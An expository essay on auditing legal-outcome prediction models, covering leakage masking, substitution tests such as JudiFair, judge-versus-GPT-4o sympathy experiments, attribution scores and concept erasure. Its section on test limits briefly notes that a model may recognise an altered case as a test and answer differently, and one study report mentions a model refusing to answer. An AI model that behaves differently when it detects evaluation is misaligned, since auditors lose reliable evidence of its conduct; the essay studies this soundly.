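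To test reliance, the researchers left the full model unchanged and removed the suspect phrases from the test claims. If the model depends on those phrases, it should make more mistakes without them. The model's score fell by 1.42 points.

The last intervention tests *recoverability*, meaning whether a model trained without the suspect phrases can do as well as one trained with them. The retrained model scored 0.65 points below the original. Watson and colleagues conclude that models rely on shortcuts when these are available but can still find genuine legal information, so judgments remain usable as data if researchers audit them first.

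The 200 phrases can be enough to predict well even though removing them reduces accuracy only slightly, because the other phrases may carry much of the same information.

The comparison with the experts is less informative than it seems. The experts could read the giveaway phrases too, so access to them cannot by itself explain why the models did better. But the experts had not studied 32,030 labelled claims, from which a model can learn how often each type of claim succeeds and which phrases go with which result.

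### Could the drop be noise?

With 1,128 independent test claims, an accuracy of around 65% has a margin of error of nearly three points either way, twice the drop after masking. But comparing two versions of a model on the same claims is more precise, because only the claims that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference.

If the 1.42 points were accuracy, the masked version would have made 16 more mistakes than the original. That difference would be hard to attribute to chance if masking had turned 28 right answers into wrong ones and 12 wrong answers into right ones, but chance could reasonably explain it if the counts were 58 and 42. Watson and colleagues do not report these counts or give any confidence intervals or significance tests.

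Two things add to the uncertainty. Judgments in the data set contain 2.5 claims on average, and claims from the same judgment share a summary of the facts, so the model's mistakes on them are likely to be correlated. Macro-F1 gives the "other" outcomes a third of the weight, although they make up only about 12% of claims.

The 1.42-point drop is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the suspect phrases. The retrained model's 0.77-point advantage over the masked one is weaker evidence still, so the study cannot show that retraining recovered any of the lost performance. The study better supports the claim that a model can do nearly as well without these particular phrases, because that claim requires only a small difference, which the study found. The important question is what the remaining 4,800 phrases contain.

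### What survives the masking?

Three-word phrases overlap, so "The claimant failed to establish" contains "the claimant failed", "claimant failed to" and "failed to establish". Suppose the audit flagged only "claimant failed to". Blanking out those words in the text would also have removed the other two phrases. Deleting the phrase only from the model's list may have left the other two in place, along with the information that Kowal failed to establish her case. Watson and colleagues describe the phrases as both "masked" and "removed" and do not say how they handled overlaps.

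The audit may also have missed giveaways that do not overlap with anything on the list. A law professor and a doctoral candidate checked a sample of 30 audited phrases, only ten of which DeepSeek had cleared. If one in ten of all the cleared phrases gives the result away, the retrained model still had about 480 giveaways, more than twice as many as the researchers removed. A sample of ten is too small to rule that out. The retrained model's score of 61.62 may therefore reflect genuine legal information, leakage that the audit missed, or both.

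The audit can also err in the other direction. In British employment law, "unauthorised deduction from wages" is a type of claim, and a worker whose employer has withheld pay can write it on the ET1 form months before a hearing. If such claims often succeed, a lawyer would want a forecast to take that into account. But the same words can appear in a finding that the employer made an unauthorised deduction from the worker's wages, which does reveal the result. Telling the two uses apart requires reading the surrounding sentence.

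"Respondents failed to" has the same problem. A summary might state that the respondents failed to hold a meeting with Kowal before dismissing her, and that failure could be why she should win. Masking the phrase would then remove a lawful reason from the input.

The high score from the suspect phrases also suggests that many of them are not obvious giveaways. If both groups had the same mix of outcomes, a model that got all 289 leaky claims right and guessed on the others would have a macro-F1 of at most about 54. The real model scored 56 with the suspect phrases alone, and it is unlikely to have got every leaky claim right, so it was probably also learning from suspect phrases in claims that neither annotator had marked. Some of those phrases may be subtle leakage, since the annotators were asked about outcomes that the text revealed explicitly, while others may identify the type of claim.

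### When experts disagree about leakage

The professor and the doctoral candidate agreed on 22 of the 30 phrases (73%). With so few phrases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 86%, and random labels would agree 50% of the time. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% of the phrases and with the professor on 53%. Since DeepSeek had flagged 20 of the 30, a reviewer who called every phrase leakage would also have agreed with it 67% of the time.

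Watson and colleagues reply that their interventions need a list that covers many strong cues, even if some entries are wrong. This is a reasonable defence of the reliance test, because removing some innocent phrases along with the giveaways should, if anything, make the drop larger, and the drop was still small. The defence does not work for the sufficiency test, where lawful information in the list raises the score and makes leakage look more powerful than it is. It also does not help with recoverability, which depends on how many giveaways the audit missed.

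If two lawyers disagree about one phrase in four, the estimated share of a model's accuracy that comes from leakage depends on whose list the researchers use, so no single figure can represent it. It would help to show reviewers whole sentences and to ask them something more definite than whether a phrase sounds like a giveaway, such as whether Kowal's lawyer could have known the information on the day the employer replied to the claim. Some answers would still be uncertain, but the reviewers would be disagreeing about a date and a document.

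### Accuracy from 5% of the words

A model may rely on words that don't look like giveaways to anyone. In *Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues studied Legal-BERT, a neural language model trained on legal text. The model had to predict which articles of the human rights convention the European court had found a state to have violated, using a data set of about 11,000 cases.

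Researchers masked each word of a case in turn and measured how far the model's score for the correct answer fell. They then kept only the 5% of words that had caused the largest falls. With those words alone, Legal-BERT had an F1 score of 66.7, which is 92% of its original 72.4. The most common of them included "the", "of", "to", "and", commas and full stops. In one case, masking a single square bracket changed the prediction from no violation to violations of six articles.

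Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model relies on words with little meaning. If so, writing style is one possible explanation, since writers differ in their use of small words and punctuation. But the 92% is weaker evidence than it seems.

The words were chosen by their effect on the score for the *correct* answer, so the selection itself used the court's decision. A long case contains words that push the model in different directions. Keeping only those that push it towards the right answer gives the model help it would not have with a new case.

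Small words would also be common in almost any selection, because they are common in English. Chen and colleagues found that word frequencies in the selected 5% resembled those in the training data, and concluded that the model had learned the imbalance in that data. But word frequencies in a random 5% of the words would also resemble those in the training data.

Their robustness tests also suggest that the bracket was a rare exception. When they masked a function word such as "the", 99.8% of Legal-BERT's predictions on this task stayed the same. The model may still rely on such words, because hundreds of others remain in the text when one is masked. A better test would choose the 5% without using the court's decision and compare the result with that for a random 5%. It would also remove all the function words at once and measure how much accuracy falls.

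## How can an auditor test for a cue that is already suspected?

Watson and colleagues deleted suspect phrases from the Employment Tribunal summaries to see how much worse a predictor did without them. An auditor who suspects a particular cue can instead change its value. If Marta Kowal's predicted chance of winning drops from 60% to 45% when only the judge's name changes, the predictor is using the name.

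An auditor can run Kowal's claim through a model a thousand times, with a different judge's name each time. Nobody can run this experiment on a court, because a tribunal decides the claim once, before one judge. Research on asylum judges therefore has to rely on many cases randomly assigned to judges.

### The substitution test

The auditor works through five steps:

1. Choose the cue, and leave out any case in which a judge could lawfully consider it.
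2. List the alternative values, such as the other judges who sit at the same tribunal office.
3. Rewrite each case once for each value. Everything that depends on the cue has to change with it (pronouns, for example, if the cue is sex), and everything else has to stay the same.
4. Run the same model on the original and on each rewritten version, in separate queries.
5. Compare each pair of predictions.

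Suppose there are n pairs. For pair i, call the predicted probability of a win pᵢ with the original text and qᵢ with the rewritten text. Two numbers then summarise the results:

mean shift = (1/n) × Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)

flip rate = (number of pairs in which the predicted outcome changes) / n

Large shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the mean, so it helps to add a measure that ignores direction:

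mean absolute shift = (1/n) × Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ|

The table below uses invented numbers. Six claimants with Polish surnames, including Kowal, have claims before the same judge. The model predicts a win whenever its estimated probability of a win is above 50%. The auditor first gives all six claimants English surnames, then restores their real names and changes the judge.

| Claim | Original | English surname | Different judge |
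|---|---|---|---|
| Kowal | 60% | 64% | 45% (flip) |
| Second | 55% | 59% | 42% (flip) |
| Third | 44% | 48% | 58% (flip) |
| Fourth | 43% | 47% | 57% (flip) |
| Fifth | 80% | 84% | 78% |
| Sixth | 20% | 24% | 22% |
| Mean shift | | +4 points | 0 |
| Mean absolute shift | | 4 points | 10 points |
| Flip rate | | 0% | 67% |

Replacing the Polish surnames with English ones raises every prediction by four points, but no predicted outcome changes because no claim was close enough to 50%. An auditor who counted only changed outcomes would clear a model that gives every claimant with a Polish surname a lower chance.

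Changing the judge's name flips four of the six predictions, but the mean shift is zero. This could happen if the model had learned that the second judge is stricter about some kinds of dismissal and more lenient about others. An auditor who looked only at the mean shift would wrongly conclude that the judge's name made no difference.

Some predictions will change no matter what the auditor edits. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) notes that a language model may give different answers to identical text even at temperature 0, the setting that minimises randomness. The auditor therefore needs to measure how much the predictions change when the same text is entered twice, and when an irrelevant detail of similar length is changed, such as the warehouse's street address. It also helps to change a fact that should affect the prediction. If the model still gives Kowal 60% when the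 text states that her employer met her twice before dismissing her, it may not be using most of the text. In that case, getting the same prediction after changing the judge's name would be only weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on such names.

### Swapping the lower court in Swiss appeals

The Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland hears appeals from lower courts, and its statements of facts name the court that made the earlier decision. *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) tests whether that name affects a model's prediction that an appeal will succeed or fail. In this test, called Lower Court Insertion, legal experts marked the name in each statement of facts, and the researchers replaced it with the names of other lower courts to produce 1,127 altered texts in German, French and Italian. The name is about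 7 words long, in texts that average 350 words.

The researchers tested six versions of a predictor based on BERT, an older kind of neural language model. They averaged falls and rises in the predicted probability separately so they could not cancel out. The average fall ranged from 1.3 to 6.1 percentage points and the average rise from 1.3 to 6.5, depending on the version and the language. The new name changed the predicted outcome, in either direction, in 0.6% to 9.2% of the altered texts.

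The next table compares predictors trained on one language with a single predictor trained on all three.

| Language | Training | Macro-F1 | Average fall | Average rise | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | One language | 69.1 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.7% |
| German | All three | 68.7 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 5.1% |
| French | One language | 71.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 4.9% |
| French | All three | 70.8 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 3.1% |
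| Italian | One language | 67.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.3% |
| Italian | All three | 70.6 | 6.1 | 2.7 | 9.2% |

The data set has only about 4,000 Italian cases, against 50,000 in German and 31,000 in French, so training on all three languages had the most potential to improve predictions for Italian. Macro-F1 for Italian rose by nearly three points, but the share of flips rose sevenfold. Santosh and colleagues suggest that the joint predictor may have learned correlations between particular courts and outcomes instead of the reasons for the decisions. This pattern did not appear in the other languages. In German, flips became more common although the average shifts became slightly smaller.

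These results show that a court's name can change a prediction, but the smaller shifts are hard to interpret. Averaging only the falls gives a number above zero for any model that reacts at all to a change in wording. The researchers did not replace seven other words for comparison, so a shift of one or two points may reflect sensitivity to any edit.

The flips also come from very few cases. There were 27 German test cases and 13 German court names, which gives 351 altered texts. For the German-only predictor, 2.3% of these texts flipped from success to failure. That is eight texts, and all eight could be versions of a single borderline case. Judging from these numbers, the researchers probably inserted every court name into every case, regardless of its subject. A court's name can indicate the region and the area of law, so some of the altered texts may describe appeals that could not exist.

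### JudiFair: 65 factors in Chinese criminal cases

Hu and colleagues applied the same idea on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, JudiFair, starts from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and 65 factors that should not affect the sentence. Some concern the defendant or victim, such as sex, ethnicity, wealth and sexual orientation. Others concern the procedure, such as the judge's age, the level of the court and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The factors have 161 possible values in total, and combining each judgment with each value gives 177,100 case descriptions.

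For each factor, the researchers found the sentence in the judgment that stated it and replaced that sentence with an alternative. They gave each version to a language model in a separate query and recorded the prison term it returned. They tested 16 models and used three measures.

The first, *inconsistency*, is a flip rate for sentences. For each factor, let p be the share of judgments in which the model's answer changes when the factor changes, and let w be the number of judgments available for that factor:

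inconsistency = Σ (w × p) / Σ w

At temperature 0, the average over 15 models was more than 15%. A change of one month counts as much as a change of ten years, and the figure includes any changes that rerunning the same text would have produced.

*Bias* means a shift in a consistent direction. Hu and colleagues measured it with a regression:

ln(sentence in months + 1) = level of this judgment + effect of the value + error

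Each judgment has its own level, so the regression compares it only with its own altered versions. An effect of 0.05 means a sentence about 5% longer. One value of each factor serves as the reference, which leaves 96 effects to estimate. With a significance threshold of 10%, about ten of the 96 would look significant by luck alone. The researchers therefore calculated the probability of getting at least k significant effects by luck:

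P = Σ C(96, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(96 − j), summed from j = k to 96

For k = 16, this is about 3%. By this test, 14 of the 15 models had a larger number of significant effects than chance would explain. The formula assumes that the 96 results are independent. They may not be if they come from the same judgments, but only strong dependence could explain that result in 14 models.

The biases often matched those that earlier research had found in human courts. Where the defendant's sex made a difference, models generally gave women shorter sentences, and where rural household registration made a difference, it tended to lengthen the sentence. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, while the victim's age had one in only a single model. Sexual orientation also affected some models, although Chinese judgments rarely mention it, so the models may have learned that bias from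 other text.

Court level was among the factors with the most bias. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model trained on judgments could learn to associate those courts with long sentences. In JudiFair, the crime stays the same when the court changes, so the longer sentence is unjustified.

*Unequal error*, which Hu and colleagues call imbalanced inaccuracy, occurs when the model's sentence is further from the real one for one version of the text than for another. Suppose a court sentenced a man to 24 months. If a model gives 18 months when the text describes a man and 30 when it describes a woman, it is biased, but both errors are six months. If it gives 24 and 30, it is biased and its errors are unequal. The researchers ran the same regression with the size of the error in place of the sentence, and again found significant effects in 14 of 15 models.

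This measure adds less than it seems to. The court gave the 24-month sentence to a man, and nobody knows what it would have given a woman. The models' sentences were also far too long, with an average error of about 65 months. When a model's sentences are already too long, any value that lengthens them further also increases the error, so bias and unequal error will tend to occur together.

### Were more accurate models more biased?

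Hu and colleagues found that models whose predicted sentences were closer to the real ones had more significant biases. Their explanation is that models learn from court records, so a model that reproduces the courts' decisions more closely will also reproduce the courts' prejudices. The Italian results from Switzerland fit this explanation, since accuracy and reliance on the court's name rose together.

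Another possible explanation is that the more accurate models were also more consistent, which could have made more of their biases detectable without making them larger. Hu and colleagues counted statistically significant effects, and an effect of a given size is easier to detect when a model's output is less random. They found that the more inconsistent models had fewer significant biases, and that raising the temperature reduced the number further. They conclude that randomness can mask bias. Comparing the average size of the effects would help to separate the two explanations.

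In either case, an auditor can't treat high accuracy as a sign that a model does not use impermissible cues. Newer or larger models did not show less bias in this sample, although most of the 16 were small or medium-sized models that do not reason at length before answering. The only reasoning model in the sample, from DeepSeek, was not significantly fairer.

### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 made similar changes with newer models, but neither directly replicates JudiFair because they used different cases and factors.

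A model can be less biased than people on one cue and more biased on another. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models from 2025, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, for cognitive biases. The halo effect, in which someone's prestige makes people judge them more favourably, was smaller in the models than in people. The "virtuous victim" effect, a tendency to think better of people's character because someone has wronged them, was larger. Results varied between models and between runs of the same model, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes refused to answer.

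Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in controversial American criminal cases, producing 432,000 decisions. Wu kept the facts of each case the same and varied the defendant's background and courtroom statement. Emotional appeals could lead to harsher verdicts, an effect that an auditor would miss by checking only whether a plea for sympathy helps the defendant. The jurors' political ideology also strongly affected severity, but Wu had assigned each juror an ideology. The models can therefore act out a political outlook, but the result doesn't show that they would apply one without being told to.

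### The sympathetic defendant

Researchers have run one of these experiments on both judges and a language model. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), 32 American federal judges each had 55 minutes to decide an appeal from the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had sent supplies to an armed group that he knew was committing atrocities. The legal question was whether this was enough to make him guilty of aiding and abetting, or whether he also had to have directed his help specifically at the crimes.

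The researchers varied the defendant and the precedent. Some judges read about a regretful, conciliatory Croat and others about a hateful Serbian nationalist. Each judge also received one of two earlier decisions by the same tribunal, one favouring the prosecution and the other the defence. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

The judges upheld the Serb's conviction in 13 of 15 cases and the Croat's in 7 of 17, a gap of 45 percentage points. The precedent had no detectable effect, although the judges focused on it and on other legal and policy points in their written reasons. Three judges seem to have entered the wrong decision by mistake, since their reasons support the opposite result. Correcting those three would reduce the gap to 40 points.

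Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and got the opposite result. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but the defendant's character did not. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, had found a similar pattern when they ran the same experiment with 91 law students.

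Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the AI model Claude drafted and they edited, reports that GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that the pattern also held in an experiment on which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

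Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found more flexibility. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, using six sets of short cases and about 50,000 decisions. Asking the models to consider sympathy made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained much more rigid than people. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded legal rules when told to decide by justice. The result of a substitution test therefore holds only for the instructions the model was given, so an auditor should use the same instructions that the court's software would use.

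The human result is less certain than the comparison suggests, because with only 32 judges the true gap could be anywhere from about 12 to 67 points. *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries, including the United States, and found a gap of only nine points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). *Law Matters – Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected them. So it's doubtful that judges in general are as easily swayed as the first experiment implied.

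Posner and Saran do not think GPT-4o is a better judge for ignoring a defendant's remorse. *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025) quotes their view that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad result. Posner and Saran add that a model that decides like a student is probably a worse judge than a professional. A defendant's remorse has no bearing on whether he aided a crime, so GPT-4o followed the law in ignoring this cue, though Posner and Saran may be right about judging in general.

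JudiFair found bias in almost every model, while sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's decisions. These findings are compatible because the two tests measure different outputs. A small influence can change a prison sentence given in months, but it may be too weak to change a decision to uphold or overturn a conviction. If the precedent was already decisive for GPT-4o, its decisions would not have revealed a slight influence from sympathy. Similarly, the surname swap in the invented example changed every probability but no predicted outcome.

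### Limits of the test

An auditor can swap only a cue that somebody has thought of. Legal experts drew up JudiFair's unusually long list of 65 factors, but no expert would have listed the square bracket that changed a prediction in one human rights case.

The altered text also has to remain believable. If Kowal becomes Cole but still has a Polish interpreter and a degree from Kraków, the model may react to the mismatch. The interpreter and the degree also remain as proxies for her origin. Replacing them as well would make the text coherent, but the auditor would then be testing several changes at once. The war crimes experiment has this problem too, because its two defendants differed in nationality, remorse and public statements, and it can't show which of these influenced the judges.

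A sentence about the defendant's sexual orientation is unusual in a Chinese judgment, so a model may treat it as relevant just because it is there. Comparing two versions that state different orientations is therefore safer than comparing one that states an orientation with one that doesn't. Some language models may also recognise that an altered case is a test and answer differently as a result.

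A shift is evidence of a fault only if the cue has no lawful role in the case. Hu and colleagues therefore excluded certain crimes when testing certain factors. A defendant's occupation, for example, may be legally relevant to a charge of accepting bribes. Spamann and colleagues point out that the general's attitude is irrelevant to his guilt, but that a court may consider it in sentencing. The same pair of texts can therefore be used to test a model's verdicts, but not the prison terms it produces. For a mixed cue such as an asylum seeker's nationality, the shift may be partly lawful.

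If swapping the cue changes no predictions, the result covers only the values and cases the auditor tried. Replacing Kowal with Nowak, another Polish surname, would probably leave the prediction unchanged even in a model that penalises Polish claimants. The number of cases matters too. If the true flip rate is r, the probability of seeing no flips in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. An auditor who swaps the judge's name in 100 claims and finds no flips can rule out a flip rate much above 3%, but not a lower one. In a system that handled 30,000 similar claims a year, 3% would be 900 people whose predicted outcome depended on their judge's name.

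## Do attribution scores and internal probes show what a predictor used?

A substitution test shows the effect of one change at a time, such as how Marta Kowal's 60% moves when the judge's name changes. Attribution methods instead divide a prediction among all the parts of the input, so an auditor could in principle read off how many points came from the employer's failure to meet her and how many from the judge. Probes and concept erasure examine the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. All of these methods reliably produce results, but it is harder to tell whether the results describe what the model used.

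### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Suppose a very simple predictor starts at 30%, adds 20 points if the employer held no meeting, and adds 10 if Judge A hears the claim. Kowal gets both additions, so her prediction is 60%. It seems obvious that the judge contributed 10 points, but an attribution score always compares the case with some reference, often the average case in the data. Suppose half the employers held no meeting and Judge A heard a quarter of the claims. For a predictor that only adds up its features, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives this formula for one common type of attribution score, the Shapley value:

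Shapley value = weight × (value in this case − average value)

The missing meeting's score is 20 × (1 − 0.5) = 10 points, and the judge's is 10 × (1 − 0.25) = 7.5. They add up to the 17.5-point gap between Kowal's 60% and the average prediction of 42.5%. If the auditor took the averages from Judge A's claims alone, the judge's score would be zero, although changing the judge's name would still lower the prediction for Kowal by 10 points.

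Most predictors do more than add. The general Shapley formula comes from game theory, where it shares a cost among the people who incurred it. Let v(S) be the prediction when the features in the set S have their real values and all the others have reference values. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. In practice, the auditor starts from the reference case and switches the features to their real values one at a time, in a random order. The Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when feature i switches. Ten features already have 3.6 million possible orders, so software usually samples them.

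Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a cheaper method for neural networks, called integrated gradients. A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when an input changes slightly. The gradient at Kowal's actual case can be zero if the prediction has already levelled off, so the method adds up gradients along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the real input x:

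IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

For text, the reference can be an input in which every word's numerical code is zero. The auditor calculates the gradient at 20 to 300 evenly spaced points on the line between the reference and the actual input, then multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the two inputs. The scores should add up to F(x) − F(x′). If the total is off by more than about 5%, the auditor needs more points.

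The two methods can disagree even about a tiny model. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example F = min(x₁, x₂), which outputs the smaller of two inputs. Let x₁ = 1 be the strength of Kowal's evidence and x₂ = 3 the leniency of her judge. The reference value for both inputs is 0.

| | Evidence | Judge's leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
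| Output if only this value falls to 0 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated gradients gives evidence all the credit because evidence is the smaller number, and so sets the output, along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3). The Shapley value splits the credit equally because whichever feature is switched second raises the output from 0 to 1, and each feature comes second in half the orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

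Neither attribution settles whether the judge matters. Integrated gradients gives the judge an attribution of zero, but replacing her with a judge whose leniency is 0 would reduce Kowal's score to zero. The Shapley value of 0.5 suggests that she matters, but replacing her with a judge whose leniency is 2 would not change Kowal's score.

### Correlated features

Software for Shapley values also differs in how it handles missing features. One version fills them in with reference values, which can create the same mismatches as a careless substitution test. Another, the conditional version, averages over real cases that share the known feature values. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that the conditional version can give credit to a feature the model never uses. In a diabetes predictor that used three of its ten features, the other seven still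 received nonzero scores.

If claimants with Polish surnames mostly file at one tribunal office, and a model uses only the office, the conditional version may give the surname a substantial score. An auditor could then wrongly accuse the developer of using surnames. The score is still useful, because it suggests that the office may be acting as a proxy.

Retraining makes correlated features even harder to rank. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning free of ties. Retraining with a different random seed can reverse the order of two interchangeable features half the time. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. Its remedy is to average the scores of at least 25 separately trained models and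 accept ties.

Caraker and colleagues conclude that Shapley-based audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable when features are correlated. This is a serious problem for anyone judging a training method, or a system that its developer retrains every few months. It is less serious for an auditor with one fixed model, because their theorem allows a faithful and complete ranking of that model's features.

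Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that attribution scores can be interpreted only relative to the assumptions behind them, and that researchers should report those assumptions. A developer can also manipulate explanations computed after a prediction to hide the model's use of impermissible cues.

### Reading and erasing a concept inside the model

A neural language model turns the text of a claim into a list of numbers, and its last layer converts that list into a prediction. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from the same list. To test for nationality, an auditor would label several hundred claims by whether the claimant is Polish, run them through the model and save the list for each. She would then train the probe on most of the claims and compare its accuracy on the rest with the base rate.

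A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it. Suppose the probe reads two numbers from the model: the strength of the claim, and a 1 for Polish claimants or a 0 for everyone else. If the model's last layer uses only the first number, the probe can identify every Polish claimant even though nationality has no effect on the prediction. Models can easily contain such unused information, because many learn from general text before they learn to predict outcomes.

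*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) found that how well a probe could read grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, from BERT was not correlated with how much the model's performance depended on them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar mismatch in GPT-2.

Concept erasure tests use directly, by removing the concept and checking whether the predictions change. In the simplest version, the auditor takes the direction w that the probe uses, scaled to length 1, and removes it from the list of numbers h:

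h′ = h − (w · h) w

If Kowal's list is (2, 1) and w is (0, 1), the erased list is (2, 0). A last layer that uses only the first number still outputs 2, so it was not using nationality. If the last layer adds the two numbers, its output drops from 3 to 2.

The auditor then trains a new probe to check that the concept is gone. She should also erase a random direction for comparison, since any deletion may do some damage. *Probing via Prompting* warns that the deletion may still remove other information along with the concept. If most Polish claimants file at one office, erasing nationality may also erase some information about the office.

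Erasing a direction removes only what a linear probe can find, and a linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the network's internal values. Suppose two of these values have the same sign for Polish claimants and opposite signs for everyone else. No weighted sum separates the groups, so a linear probe may find nothing. A later layer could still recover whether a claimant is Polish by, in effect, multiplying the two values.

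Both methods also need a concept that someone has chosen in advance, unlike sparse autoencoders, which search for recurring patterns without labels.

### A test on human rights cases

*Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction* (Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh, 2024) applied attribution and erasure to a version of Legal-BERT trained on about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The predictor reads the facts of a case and chooses one of three labels for each article of the European Convention on Human Rights: no violation claimed, claimed violation found, or claim rejected.

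| Correct label | Number in test set | Predicted correctly | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not claimed | 12,279 | 12,117 | 96.0 |
| Violation found | 1,355 | 1,056 | 78.4 |
| Claim rejected | 842 | 87 | 17.0 |

The predictor identified only about one in ten of the 842 rejected claims. For 580 of them, it predicted that nobody had made the claim.

The researchers scored each paragraph of the facts with two methods, integrated gradients and contrastive explanations. The second method masks a paragraph and measures the effect on the part of the model's internal activity that separates the predicted outcome from an alternative, such as rejection from violation. They then checked whether the high-scoring paragraphs were the ones the court referred to in its decision. The table shows Spearman correlations, which are 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match exactly.

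| Correct label | Integrated gradients | Contrastive explanations | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not claimed | −0.036 | 0.041 | 0.011 |
| Violation found | −0.003 | 0.088 | −0.016 |
| Claim rejected | 0.018 | 0.094 | 0.045 |

The correlations range from 0.003 to 0.094 in absolute value. The highest is not statistically significant (p = 0.233), and random scores reached 0.045 on the same class. Correlations for integrated gradients never exceeded 0.036 in absolute value. The correlations were equally weak with Longformer, a model that accepts longer texts.

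Staliūnaitė and colleagues also examined a Slovenian custody case in which the predictor correctly predicted that the court would reject a father's claim that his trial had been unfair. The contrastive method gave its highest score to a paragraph about the father's failure to submit documents, which the court had cited. Its second-highest score went to a paragraph about the mother's refusal to cooperate with supervised meetings. Integrated gradients gave its highest score to a paragraph about an order giving the father four hours a week with his daughter. They read the last two paragraphs as support for his claim, and so as poor explanations for its rejection. But a judge would have to consider facts on both sides, so a good predictor might rely on them too.

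For the erasure test, Staliūnaitė and colleagues used 27 legal concepts that experts had marked in other projects. Seven were types of argument, such as "distinguishing", in which a court explains why an earlier case does not apply. The other 20, such as whether the hearing was public, concerned the right to a fair trial. Erasing a concept never significantly changed the predictor's performance, and the largest fall in F1 was 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers conclude that these models "are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning".

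### What could explain the erasure result?

Erasure probably did not cause the apparent fall of 0.26 in F1 for rejected claims, from 0.39 to 0.13, though a fall that size is not small. The experts' concepts came from two different sets of cases, and the study gives only one baseline score without erasure. That baseline, 0.39, appears to belong to the fair-trial cases, while the 0.13 comes from the other set. On the development data, a separate set of cases used for checking, the same comparison would mean that erasing an argument type *raised* F1 from 0.13 to as much as 0.50.

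Comparisons within the same set of cases give smaller changes. Among the fair-trial concepts, the largest fall was 0.16, in the score for violations, after the researchers erased the concept of whether the applicant could fairly examine witnesses. Other erasures raised the score. In the Longformer experiment, the baseline seems to match the argument cases instead, and erasing an argument type never lowered F1 by more than 0.02. So the claim that erasure did little still holds, but there are several possible reasons for the small effect.

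The predictor may not have encoded the concepts that erasure was meant to remove. For 12 of the 27, the probe had an F1 of zero on the test cases before erasure, meaning it correctly identified no case containing the concept. The test sets were also so small that they could easily miss a real effect. The reported accuracies are consistent with about 22 test cases for the argument types and 32 for the fair-trial concepts.

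A more basic problem is that the researchers labeled a fair-trial concept "present" whichever way the finding went. Erasing "public hearing" therefore removes the information that the question came up, whereas a judge's reason would be that the hearing was or was not public. The argument-type labels are also a problem because they describe how the court later reasoned. The predictor received only the facts, so it had little chance to use those arguments.

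A model can sometimes recover a concept after a linear erasure, but that objection is weaker here because the researchers had replaced the last part of the predictor with a simple linear layer, which can't multiply numbers to recover a hidden concept. The timing of the erasure worries me more. They erased each concept from the last internal list of numbers, after the earlier layers had done nearly all the computation. If those layers had already used the lack of a lawyer to compute a signal that the trial was unfair, that signal could remain after the concept was erased.

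### Poor explanations, poor labels or poor reasoning?

The low correlations could mean that the model did not use the facts that mattered, that the attribution methods failed to detect that it used them, or that the court's references are a poor guide to which facts mattered. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

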